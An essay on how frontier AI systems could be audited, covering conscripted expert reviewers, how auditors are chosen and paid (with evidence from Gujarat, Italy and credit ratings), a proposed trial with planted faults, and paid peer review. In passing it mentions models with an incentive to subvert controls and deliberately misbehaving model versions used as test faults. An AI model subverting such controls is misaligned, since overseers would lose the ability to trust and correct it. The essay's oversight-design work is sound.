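In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a faster process in which AI companies' chatbots would first consult the public on a huge scale, followed by online deliberation between people, then national assemblies and a global one. She acknowledges that chatbots are not neutral and that a few companies control them. These problems may be tolerable in a first draft of general principles, but they would be absurd in an audit, because the company's own product would be collecting and summarising reviewers' opinions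 of that product.

Few citizens would have to serve. If each of 20 audits a year had its own panel of 100, they would need 2,000 people, or fewer than one in 25,000 British adults. But assemblies usually let people decline invitations, so those who attend tend to be more interested in politics than those who don't. Making service a duty, like jury service, would correct this bias.

It is less clear what should happen after the panel reports. President Macron promised to submit the French convention's proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to direct implementation. The convention made 149 proposals, and the government did not implement most of them in their original form. A safety panel would have the same weakness if ministers could ignore it. But if its decisions were binding, the panel would still dissolve after its verdict and no member would answer for a mistake,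 whereas a licensed auditor could lose its licence.

### Compulsory service for qualified experts

No one seems to have published a detailed proposal to compel experts to audit frontier AI. The design here combines existing practices, mainly jury service and the duties that some professions impose on their members. Governments have also planned to conscript people by skill. For example, the US Selective Service System has a standby plan for drafting health workers, which Congress would have to activate.

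The pool might contain 2,000 machine-learning researchers, security engineers, biologists, statisticians and investigators. A public body such as the UK AI Security Institute would keep the register and draw 12 people with a mix of skills for each audit. It would train them for a week, and they would then work for four weeks, in line with AEF-1. It would pay them their normal salary plus a premium, funded by a levy on developers.

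These 12 people could not run the audit alone. Working four weeks each, they would contribute about 11 person-months, less than half the time Apollo is devoting to a single kind of risk at OpenAI. A permanent lead auditor would plan the work and be responsible for the report. The conscripts would repeat tests, sample records and attack the system. Each would then state whether the evidence supported the auditor's conclusion, and could publish a dissent if it didn't.

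Twenty audits a year is a plausible number under the FRONTIER Act. Its top tier covers roughly five companies, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Two verifier reports and one compliance audit for each company make 15, and compliance audits of five smaller developers would bring the total to 20. The number of reviewers needed each year is then

20 × 12 = 240.

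If nobody serves twice in a year, a member of the pool has a yearly chance of service of

240 / 2,000 = 12%.

Many of the best-qualified people work for a developer, own shares in one or have recently left one. If such conflicts exclude 800 people, the chance for the other 1,200 rises to

240 / 1,200 = 20%.

Over five years, the chance of at least one call-up is 1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 47% in the full pool and 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% in the smaller one.

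A government would probably want to exempt people for a while after they had served. But if nobody could serve more than once in five years, the scheme would need 5 × 240 = 1,200 people. That is the whole of the smaller pool, so there would be no one to replace people excused for illness or hardship. The lottery would also become a rota, and near the end of each cycle a company could work out who was left to serve.

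Specialists would be called more often than these averages suggest. Suppose every audit needs two experts in biological weapons, and the pool contains 100, of whom 40 have conflicts of interest. With 20 audits a year, the scheme has to fill 40 places from the remaining 60 people, so each has a 67% chance of serving every year. Compulsion can spread general work across many people, but it does much less to relieve the few whose skills are already most in demand. A later section considers whether a pool of this size exists.

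### What the law allows

In *Butler v. Perry* (1916), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Florida law that required able-bodied men to work on the roads for six days a year. The Court held that the constitutional ban on involuntary servitude did not stop the state from enforcing duties that people owe it, such as jury and military service. Congress could cite the case in support of a duty to audit. But Florida's duty applied to most men of working age, and a court might be less willing to uphold one that applied only to a few thousand researchers.

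The rules on expert witnesses are a closer parallel to auditing, but a less encouraging one. A party to a federal lawsuit can demand evidence from an expert whom neither side has hired. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may cancel or narrow the demand if it would reveal opinions that the expert formed in unrelated research. The judge may instead enforce it if the party shows a substantial need that it can't otherwise meet without undue hardship, and ensures that the expert receives reasonable compensation. About half the states have similar rules, according to *Involuntary Expert Witnesses*, a guide for universities.

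These conditions would be a good model for a law on compelled reviewers, but Rule 45 is a limited precedent. It covers opinions and information that an expert already has, and answering questions about finished research is a much smaller imposition than spending a month on new tests.

Judges can also appoint experts to advise the court instead of one side. This is the nearest legal equivalent to an official naming an auditor, but under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court "may only appoint someone who consents to act". Judges have seldom appointed even willing experts, and the Federal Judicial Center began a study to find out why. Congress could write a different rule for AI audits, but compelling auditors to serve would go beyond what federal courts can require of the experts they appoint.

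Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans forced labour but exempts work that is part of "normal civic obligations". The European Court of Human Rights has accepted jury service as such an obligation. In *Zarb Adami v. Malta* (2006), however, it found discrimination because Malta called up far more men than women, so a state has to share the duty fairly.

It is uncertain whether the exception covers a duty imposed only on experts. *Van der Mussele v. Belgium* (1983) concerned a trainee lawyer who had to defend a poor client without pay. The Court found no forced labour, partly because the work was a normal part of the profession, took less than 20 hours and came with privileges such as the exclusive right to appear in court. It expressly left open whether "normal civic obligations" include duties that fall on one category of citizens. In 2010 it also rejected a complaint from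 a German eye doctor who had to take paid shifts in an emergency service.

AI researchers have no comparable privileges, since anyone may train or test a model without a licence. A European government would have a stronger legal case for compelling them to serve if the service were short, well paid and close to their ordinary work. Article 4 also has an exception for emergencies that threaten the community. A government might invoke it after a serious AI accident, but hardly for routine audits before each release.

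### Objections to compelling experts

A duty to review AI systems might be unjust even if it were lawful. Jury service falls on nearly everyone, but this duty would fall on people because they had studied a particular subject. Conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the developers' own staff, so the work would go to academics and security engineers who had done much less to create the risk. That weakens a possible defense of the duty, that those who profit from building dangerous systems owe the public some help in checking them.

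Some people would also object to serving on moral grounds. One researcher may believe that auditing a frontier model legitimizes a project that should stop, while another may think the state should not inspect software. Countries with military conscription often let objectors do other work. An AI scheme could similarly let objectors review tests for a public institute, for example, without dealing with a developer.

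The economic objection is that compulsory labour is inefficient. Governments used to make people mend roads, as Florida did, and now tax them and pay road crews, who improve with practice. A permanent inspectorate would improve too, while conscripted reviewers would go home just as they had learned the company's tools. The best reply is that auditors can become less useful as they get to know a company, a risk that road crews don't face with roads. A steady supply of outsiders gives some protection against this.

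Service would still disrupt people's work. A month's absence might delay a professor's grant application or leave a small firm without its only security engineer. People would need the right to postpone service and to return to their jobs afterwards, and small employers might need compensation.

Compelled service should also be generously paid, unlike jury service. American federal jurors receive $50 a day, which would come to $1,250 for 25 working days. If reviewers received $10,000 a week instead, each would earn $50,000 for five weeks, and 240 of them would cost

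240 × $50,000 = $12 million a year.

Developers could easily afford this, since it is less than a fifth of what a 0.1% levy on Anthropic alone would raise.

At that price many people would serve willingly, so compulsion may not be needed. A public body could draw names at random, offer the money and let people refuse. The company still couldn't choose its reviewers, and nobody would resent being there. If half of those invited accepted, the public body would have to invite 480 of the 1,200 eligible people each year. If only 20% accepted, it would have to invite all 1,200, which would amount to a call for volunteers. A government should therefore try paid invitations first, and consider compulsion only if refusals became that common.

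Secrecy is harder to solve with money. The scheme would show confidential material to 240 new people every year. If each had a 1 in 200 chance of leaking something serious, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one leak in a year would be

1 − 0.995²⁴⁰ ≈ 70%.

The public body could reduce the risk by giving each reviewer only part of the material, on devices that stay in the building, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood. The law can also bind conscripted citizens to secrecy, as it does federal grand jurors. But access to the most sensitive material would require security vetting, which can take months and involves investigating the finances and private lives of people who did not volunteer. Foreign nationals, who make up a large part of the American AI workforce, would often not qualify.

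Unwilling reviewers might also do as little as possible. This is hard to detect in an audit, because a reviewer who barely looked can report finding nothing, and so can one who searched carefully. The public body could plant a few known faults and check who finds them. A later section covers how well jurors, conscripts and compelled peer reviewers have performed.

Resentment could do more damage outside the audit by shrinking the field the scheme depends on. If publishing a paper on biological risk put scientists on the register, some would choose another subject. A government could avoid this by offering researchers a benefit, such as free time on a public supercomputer, in exchange for agreeing to serve if selected by lottery. That agreement would also remove most of the legal doubts, but the lottery would miss anyone who didn't want the computing time.

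## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

A lottery or a pooled fund is worth the trouble only if auditors go easier on companies that choose and pay them. Researchers have tested this in several other industries, and the evidence suggests that who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays.

### The auditor's incentive

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault and is deciding whether to report it. Let *q* be the chance that an honest report loses the client, and *F* the value of the future fees from that client. Let *p* be the chance that a back-check exposes a false pass, and *L* the penalty if it does. The auditor gains from a false pass when

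*qF* > *pL*.

Say the client would bring in $3 million over the next three years, and the auditor puts the chance of losing it at 40%. Honesty then costs 0.4 × $3 million = $1.2 million on average. If a false pass has a 5% chance of coming to light and would cost the auditor $10 million in lost business and fines, the expected penalty is $0.5 million. The auditor is $0.7 million better off lying. Most of the reforms that people propose change one of the four terms:

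| Reform | What changes | *qF* | *pL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $1.2 million | $0.5 million |
| A fund pays, but the company still chooses | Nothing | $1.2 million | $0.5 million |
| A public body draws the auditor by lot | *q* falls to 2% | $0.06 million | $0.5 million |
| The auditor must leave after one more year | *F* falls to $1 million | $0.4 million | $0.5 million |
| Inspectors back-check more of the work | *p* rises to 20% | $1.2 million | $2 million |
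| A false pass costs the auditor its licence | *L* rises to $30 million | $1.2 million | $1.5 million |

With these numbers, any of the last four reforms is enough to make honesty more profitable for the auditor. Paying the auditor through a fund has no effect by itself, because the company can still switch to a more lenient auditor. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, recommend government supervision of auditors, which would raise *p* and *L* but not change *q*. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with power to revoke accreditation, which would have the same effect.

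The formula leaves out the cost of testing, which an auditor saves by inventing a result. If that saving is $0.6 million, the lottery in the table no longer deters cheating, because the total gain of $0.66 million is more than the expected penalty of $0.5 million. Drawing auditors by lot removes their reason to please the company, but they can still save money by skipping the tests. The company could also offer a drawn auditor a bribe or a consulting contract. The auditor would want at least *pL* to accept, so back-checks make corruption more expensive.

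Many auditors would report a fault even if doing so cost them money, but a company that can choose its auditor will tend to end up with one who wouldn't.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court introduced yearly audits for factories with high pollution potential. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no team could take on more than 15 factories a year, and no audit firm could stay with a factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports. Legislators and researchers now propose much the same safeguards for AI.

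They didn't work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 factories that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions. They put 233 at random into a reformed system and left the other 240 as they were. The reform had four parts:

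- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks, and arrived unannounced.
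- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, back-checkers also visited a sample of the unreformed factories, whose auditors had no warning of the checks. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of the factories within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it, but the back-checkers found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

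The reform cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't end them. In the reformed group, auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, while back-checkers found only 14% in that range.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported higher pollution at factories where auditors worked under the reformed incentives than at the others, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the scheme.

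Factories in the reformed group then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories in the other group account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

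Honest audits led only the dirtiest factories to clean up, probably because the regulator rarely imposed serious penalties on the others. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power over 70% of the time. For factories less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

### Why the experiment can't isolate random assignment

Every factory in the reformed group got the whole package, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, and they think some parts would have failed by themselves. If factories had still chosen their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would have won business even with back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor paid 24,000 rupees could not have afforded the tests. Without back-checks,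 an auditor could have kept the higher fee and invented the readings as before.

Two comparisons give some evidence about the separate parts of the reform. Auditors' readings in the reformed group rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. At the unreformed factories, auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate, presumably because they expected another check. Neither comparison was randomised, so each is weaker evidence than the main result.

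The bonus can't have been the only thing keeping auditors honest. By the researchers' estimate, an honest audit cost about 26,000 rupees more per factory than auditors had been spending, while the gap between the highest and lowest rates of pay was 17,500. An auditor who made up every figure would have come out 8,500 rupees ahead, unless it faced some other penalty. Many auditors must have feared one, such as losing their certificate or their place in a well-paid scheme. The penalty they feared was probably larger than any the researchers had written down.

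### Italian towns whose auditors came by lot

A reform in Italy comes closer to testing random choice alone. Mayors used to choose the auditors who checked their towns' accounts. Under a 2011 law, the local office of the Interior Ministry draws them by computer from a list of accountants who have asked to be on it. National rules kept the fee within narrow limits before and after, so the law changed who chose the auditor but not the pay. Each town switched when its current auditor's three-year term ran out, at different times between December 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could therefore compare towns that had switched with towns still waiting, using the accounts of 5,603 municipalities.

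Random selection reduced auditors' ties to the towns they audited. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, under 1% lived in the town and 1% shared a surname with a local politician. Towns with a randomly selected auditor increased their debt repayments by 9% and their net surplus by 8%. They did this without cutting spending, mostly by collecting over 20% more property tax, some of it apparently from owners whom mayors had preferred not to pursue.

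Under the incentive model, auditors should be most lenient when they have future fees to protect. Auditors under the old system could serve two terms, so only those in their first term could hope for reappointment. The draw made more difference in towns where the last hand-picked auditor had been in a first term. Vannutelli calls this evidence suggestive, but it fits the model well.

Even so, this reform also changed several things at once. Besides introducing random selection, it ended reappointment and added almost 14,000 new auditors to the list, about 60% of the total. In small towns, most of the improvement came where the draw selected a newcomer, which suggests that new auditors mattered as well as random selection. But finances also improved in larger towns, which had to take auditors with municipal experience, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation.

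Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found the opposite result, a fall in reported surpluses of €34 to €42 per resident. They too consider this a success, because they think independent auditors forced towns to admit how bad their finances were. In central and southern Italy, the leading digits in the accounts also moved closer to the pattern that unmanipulated figures usually follow.

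The two studies define a surplus differently and use different comparisons. Most of the fall that Barone and colleagues report comes from comparing reformed towns with towns that did not switch during the study, including those in Italy's autonomous regions. Vannutelli leaves those regions out because they set their own budget rules, which seems right. Barone and colleagues' fall also shrinks to between €9 and €15 without the most extreme values, and in towns of more than 15,000 people the reported surplus rose. Vannutelli's result is probably more reliable.

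Nobody checked the true state of the Italian towns' accounts, so either a rise or a fall in the surplus could be read as proof that the auditors had become more honest. In Gujarat, by contrast, back-checkers established the true pollution levels. A study of AI audits that only counted the faults in published reports would have the same problem as the Italian research. If randomly drawn auditors reported more faults, they might be stricter, or the companies might have become more careless.

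The Italian scheme worked administratively. The office draws three names for each post, and the second takes over if the first declines. About 20% of those drawn first refused, most often because the town was far away, and fewer than 3% of towns needed another draw. These auditors had volunteered for the list, so AI researchers who hadn't volunteered would probably refuse more often. The reform was less secure politically, and in December 2019 the large municipalities won back the right to appoint the head of their audit committees. AI companies can lobby much more effectively than Italian mayors, and they would presumably try something similar.

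### Choosing and paying

The evidence from Gujarat and Italy doesn't show whether payment matters once the company can no longer choose its auditor. In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés tested this with an experiment in which participants played auditors and suppliers for real money. The auditors saw imperfect evidence about a supplier's treatment of its workers and then reported on that treatment. According to the online appendix, the researchers made the source of the fee clear by having the supplier click a button to pay while the auditor watched a screen with a message to wait for the money.

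Auditors were more lenient when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially if the evidence looked bad, but not when the supplier had only paid them. If that holds outside the laboratory, a company could keep paying for its audits as long as someone else picked the auditor, which would be much simpler than setting up a pooled fund.

The researchers also asked why the chosen auditors were lenient. These auditors were no more likely than others to believe that the supplier behaved well, so they seem to have been returning a favour. The incentive model doesn't include gratitude, and more back-checks might not remove it. Gratitude may also be stronger in AI, where evaluators and developers know each other and often work together for years. However, the stakes in this game were small, and a participant who had nothing to fear from a payer in the laboratory might fear losing a client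 worth $3 million.

Evidence from credit ratings points the other way, at least at first sight. Rating agencies once charged investors for their ratings, but later began charging the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines Standard & Poor's, which made this change in the 1970s, after Moody's had. While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match, and the increase was in bonds where it had more to gain from a generous rating, such as those that promised higher fees. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings of the same companies was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

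An issuer that pays for its rating can also take its business elsewhere, so the switch to issuer payment changed both who paid the agency and, in effect, who chose it. The bond studies are good evidence against letting a company do both, but they don't show what would happen if a company had to pay an agency it couldn't replace.

Supply-chain audits have a similar weakness. Large brands send auditors to check conditions in the factories that supply them, and sometimes the factory pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2015) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid, and also when an individual auditor had been to the factory before. The second finding supports rotating auditors. But the payer wasn't randomly assigned, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the others in ways the data don't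 capture.

The same auditors reported fewer violations when their teams had less experience or training, so competence matters as well as independence. *Monitoring the Monitors* recounts that in 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan just weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. An auditor could fail to report a locked exit through leniency or incompetence, and drawing auditors by lot would only help with leniency. Vannutelli similarly reports, in a later summary of her results from Italy, that the gains from drawing auditors by lot grew with the auditors' expertise.

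### What carries over to AI

The same incentive applies in AI, and it is probably stronger than it was in Gujarat. An Indian auditor who lost one factory could look for another among hundreds, while an AI auditor who loses one of five American frontier developers has lost a fifth of the market. Duflo and colleagues suggest that concentrated markets may do better because reputation matters more in them, but they add that recent American history is not reassuring.

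For a group like METR, which refuses company money, *F* is mostly the value of future access. A pooled fund can't provide that access, but a public body that assigned the auditor could, if the law also required the developer to let the auditor in.

Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI audits. A factory chimney gives off a definite amount of smoke, which a second engineer can measure with the same equipment. Some parts of an AI audit are similar, since an inspector can run the same test on the same saved version of a model, count the entries in a log or compare a release date with a checklist. Small differences would be normal, as they are in pollution readings, but an invented score would stand out.

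Many of the most important conclusions can't be checked against a known answer. For instance, Apollo's reviewers are to judge whether OpenAI's training gave its models an incentive to subvert controls, and two competent teams could study the same records and disagree in good faith. A bonus for matching the back-checker would then reward auditors for guessing the back-checker's conclusion, and the safest guess is usually the conventional one.

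Checking only what is easy to check has its own drawbacks. Arruñada (2026), in *Observable but not verifiable*, argues that inspection and liability push financial auditors to favour evidence they can prove over things they notice but can't document. An AI auditor might notice that engineers fall silent whenever someone mentions a particular model, which is worth knowing but would be hard to defend to an inspector. A lenient auditor could also take great care over the test scores but be generous in the judgements, where *p* is close to zero.

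A public body could partly solve this problem by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical argument by Rahman for a contract under which the employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. In an AI audit, the public body might alter a log or substitute a version of the model trained to misbehave in certain situations. It would then know the right answer, even to a question that normally has no known answer. But the method depends on how good the planted faults are, and an auditor that catches artificial deception may still miss real deception.

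The small number of specialists is a problem for back-checks as well as lotteries. In Gujarat the back-checkers came from colleges that weren't allowed to audit these factories, so they had no business to win or lose. The people who could repeat METR's work are mostly at organisations like Apollo and Transluce, which may want the same assignments. They also know each other, and the paper by Brundage and colleagues has authors from all three organisations. Even in Gujarat, the researchers worried that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the scheme lasted longer. A government institute would be a better choice for AI, since it doesn't compete for fees.

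Finally, an honest report has to have consequences for the audited company. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, but the fines under the Illinois law are so small that a developer with billions in revenue might regard them as a cost of doing business.

### A trial for AI

Five developers are far too few for an experiment in which each company gets a different system. An organiser could split the audits up instead. Suppose the five developers each have two audits a year for two years, and each audit has eight parts, such as the biology tests, the review of incident logs and the check on internal monitoring. That makes

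5 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 160 parts.

For each part, the organiser would toss three coins. The first would decide whether the developer or a lottery chose the auditor from the same list of qualified organisations. The second would decide whether the developer or a fund paid the fee, which would be the same either way. The third would decide whether the auditor worked under announced back-checks, with a penalty for inaccuracy. Each coin would split the 160 parts into two groups of roughly 80, so the trial could measure the effects of choice, payment and back-checks separately, which nobody could do in Gujarat.

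Every part would also contain one planted fault. Only the organiser and a few people at the developer would know where it was, and none of them would deal with the auditor. The main result would be the share of planted faults missing from the final report. Some auditors would miss a fault through lack of skill, but the same organisations would work under all the conditions, so the organiser could compare each organisation's results across them.

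Suppose auditors left out the fault in 29% of the parts where the developer had chosen them and in 6% of the parts where the lottery had, a gap as large as the one in Gujarat. The standard error of the difference would be

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 80 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 80) ≈ 0.057.

A gap of 23 percentage points is about four standard errors, so chance would be very unlikely to explain it. An effect half as large would be less than two standard errors, and the trial could easily miss it. Precision would be somewhat worse than this suggests, because parts that share a developer or an auditor aren't fully independent. The trial would also be too small to show whether back-checks work better when combined with a lottery, except in an extreme case.

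The trial has to last two years so that, wherever the coin lets developers choose, they can drop an auditor in the second year if they disliked the first report. Without that freedom, auditors would have no future fees to protect and the trial would test very little. Developers would have to agree to the trial, including the planted faults, or a law would have to compel them.

At $600,000 each, the top of the range for the most basic kind of audit, the 20 audits would cost $12 million in fees. The back-checks and planted faults would cost extra. The result could save much more than that. If the lottery reduced omissions and the source of the money made no difference, governments could choose the auditor by lottery and bill the developer, without building a pooled fund.

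## Does payment improve reviewers' work?

Whether the developer or a fund pays reviewers, someone has to decide how much to pay them and for what. Higher pay could persuade more people to take the work, make them finish sooner, or make them do it better, but it can do one of these without the others. For example, a generous fee might fill an audit team with people who find no more faults than volunteers would have.

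Academic journals have run the most direct tests of paying reviewers. Peer reviewers are experts who read a manuscript before publication and advise the editor on whether it is sound, a task that resembles part of an audit. They are usually unpaid, and many experts decline invitations to review.

### Three journals that paid their reviewers

*What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (Chetty, Saez and Sándor, 2014) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,500 reviewers at the Journal of Public Economics to four groups. The first group had six weeks to submit a report, and the second had four. The third also had four weeks but received $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publish how long they took.

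*Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at the medical journal Critical Care Medicine between September 2023 and March 2024. The journal alternated every two weeks between offering $250 for a review in all its invitations and offering no payment. It sent 715 invitations, 414 of them with the offer. This design is slightly weaker than randomly assigning each invitation, but reviewers didn't control when they were invited, so the two groups should be similar.

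When Biology Open began paying reviewers, it also changed how it recruited them and what it required of them. In 2024 it recruited 80 reviewers in advance for a six-month pilot. According to EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025), freelancers received £220 per manuscript, while others received a retainer of £600 a quarter and had to accept up to three manuscripts. In 2025 the journal stopped using conventional review by default. Its editor, Gorelick, explains in *Biology Open 2025* (2026) that reviewers now sign a contract beforehand and receive £220 only if they submit a good review on time.

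| Journal and payment | Invitations accepted | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of Public Economics: $100 for meeting a four-week deadline | Little or no change | Median 8 days faster than with the deadline alone | Little or no change |
| Critical Care Medicine: $250 for a review | 53% with the offer, 48% without | Median 11 days with the offer, 12 without | Median score of 75 out of 100 in both groups |
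| Biology Open in 2025: £220 for a good, punctual review | 67% under the paid system, 23% under the old one | Average of 5.5 working days to a first decision, against 37.7 | Fewer low-scoring reviews |

The figures for Biology Open come from Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*.

At Critical Care Medicine, chance could easily explain the small gap in how many people accepted the invitation to review. But 50% of invitations that offered payment led to a finished review, compared with 42% of those that didn't. Part of the reason is that people who accepted were more likely to deliver a review if they were in the paid group (94%, compared with 88% in the unpaid group).

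This was an expensive way to get more reviews, because the journal also had to pay everyone who would have written one for nothing. For every 100 invitations with the offer, it paid for about 49.8 reviews and gained about 7.6. Each extra review therefore cost roughly

(49.8 × $250) / 7.6 ≈ $1,640,

more than six times the fee. In a conference abstract, Cotton, Alam and colleagues' *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, the researchers estimate that paying for every review would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

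Biology Open's much higher acceptance rate covers only reviewers who had already signed contracts to work quickly for a fee, so it excludes anyone who disliked the terms. Some manuscripts also went through conventional review because no contracted reviewer knew the subject, so the two groups of manuscripts differed.

### Faster reviews and better reviews

Payment has a clearer effect on speed, particularly when reviewers must meet a deadline to receive it. The $100 payment at the Journal of Public Economics, which depended on a deadline, cut the median review time by eight days, while the $250 payment at Critical Care Medicine, which did not, cut it by one. *Duration and quality of the peer review process* describes a study by Thompson and colleagues in which the median first response time fell from 90 days to 70 when a journal paid. Only 1% of responses took over six months with payment,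 compared with 16% without it.

However, an organiser can get much of the gain in speed without paying. At the Journal of Public Economics, cutting the deadline from six weeks to four sped up the median review by 12 days, a larger gain than the $100 payment added. Publishing reviewers' turnaround times also helped somewhat, especially with tenured professors, who responded less to cash.

In Biology Open's 2024 pilot, all 20 manuscripts received a decision within seven working days, with an average of 4.6 (Gorelick and Clark, *Fast & Fair peer review*, 2025). Much of the time saved probably came from not having to search for reviewers. AI evaluators such as SecureBio have had to work just as fast. A public body or a pooled fund could sign up biologists and security engineers, vet them, and agree their fees in advance, so they could start on the day a developer opened access.

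Such a body would have to choose between retainers and fees for each job. At £600 a quarter, Biology Open's retainer cost less per manuscript than its freelance rate only if a reviewer handled all three manuscripts, because two came to £300 each. Gorelick and Clark found freelancers more cost-effective. With so few frontier audits, many specialists on a retainer would sit idle, but a retainer might still be worth paying to the few biological-weapons experts whose absence would delay an audit.

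The evidence on quality is weaker. Editors at Critical Care Medicine gave the paid and unpaid reviews the same median score, 75. On their scale, 71 to 80 meant that the comments helped the editor reach a decision, according to the trial's supplement, Maslove and Cotton's *Effect of incentives on peer review completion* (2025). Editors scored only 205 of the 333 reviews, so they could have missed a difference among the rest.

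Biology Open reported fewer poor reviews, which is plausible when reviewers aren't paid for poor ones. But the comparison wasn't randomised. In a critique of the 2024 pilot, Theodora Bloom of the medical publisher BMJ and others note that the editors scored the reviews on a scale with only three levels and apparently knew which ones the journal had paid for. The critique puts the pilot's cost, including staff time, at more than £2,000 per manuscript, several times what the reviewers received.

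All three journals also judged the quality of reviews by editors' opinions or decisions. An editor can find a review helpful even if the reviewer missed a serious mistake. To find out whether paid reviewers catch more errors, a journal would have to plant some in manuscripts, as in the trial of AI auditors proposed above.

Paying only for good work also gives power to whoever decides what is good. A journal editor has little reason to prefer a favourable review to a critical one, but an AI developer has a clear reason, so someone outside the company should judge the reviewers' work.

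### Small payments and goodwill

Payment may even make some people work less. Someone who reviews a system out of public spirit might see the work as a badly paid job once money is involved. Psychologists call the wish to do something for its own sake intrinsic motivation, and economists say payment "crowds out" this motivation when money replaces it as the reason for doing the work.

The best-known evidence comes from two experiments in Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). Their working paper, *Pay Enough* (1998), lists every participant's result. In the first experiment, 160 students at the University of Haifa took a test of 50 reasoning problems. Each received 60 shekels for coming. One group got nothing more, while the others got 0.1 (about three American cents), 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

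Students with no extra pay answered 28.4 questions correctly on average. Those paid 0.1 shekels per answer averaged 23.1, while those paid 1 and 3 shekels averaged 34.7 and 34.1. In the second experiment, pairs of teenagers collected for charity from door to door. Unpaid pairs raised an average of 239 shekels. Pairs promised a reward worth 1% of what they raised collected 154, and those promised 10% collected 219.

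The results are less certain than their fame suggests. By Gneezy and Rustichini's own tests, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between no pay and tiny pay about 9% of the time in the first experiment and 10% in the second. Many researchers require a figure below 5%. Both experiments found a gap in the same direction, which strengthens the evidence, but each had only 30 or 40 results per group.

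Much of the gap came from students who hardly tried. Eleven of the 40 students on the lowest rate got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the unpaid students and none on the higher rates. Without these students, the lowest-paid group averaged 30.7 and the unpaid group 33.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The tiny fee seems to have made some students think the task wasn't worth doing, and to have affected most of the others less, if at all.

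Generous pay improved scores on the test, which the students had little reason to care about, but the charity collectors did no better when paid 10% than when paid nothing. Volunteers who test AI systems because they worry about the dangers are probably more like the charity collectors, and crowdworkers who rate chatbot answers are more like the students.

Organisers may find the effect of payment hard to predict. Gneezy and Rustichini told another 53 students that they would earn 1 shekel for each correct answer a partner gave, and asked whether they wanted to give the partner 0.1 shekels of that. Forty-six agreed, giving up some of their earnings for what was likely to be a worse result.

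### Rewards for blood donors

Studies of blood donation mostly contradict the claim that small rewards do harm. Blood donation used to be the standard example of crowding out, largely because Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying donors drives away more people than it attracts. In a post for the World Bank, the economist Mario Macis describes a 2013 review in Science that he wrote with Nicola Lacetera and Robert Slonim. It covered 19 rewards that blood services had offered donors in Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina, from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off. Eighteen increased donations, and the exception was a free cholesterol test.

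Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?* quotes the review's finding that the 15 rewards with safety data showed no sign of attracting donors with something to hide, such as a risk of hepatitis. Macis thinks earlier studies went wrong by asking people about hypothetical rewards. In surveys, people had ranked free health checks among the most attractive offers.

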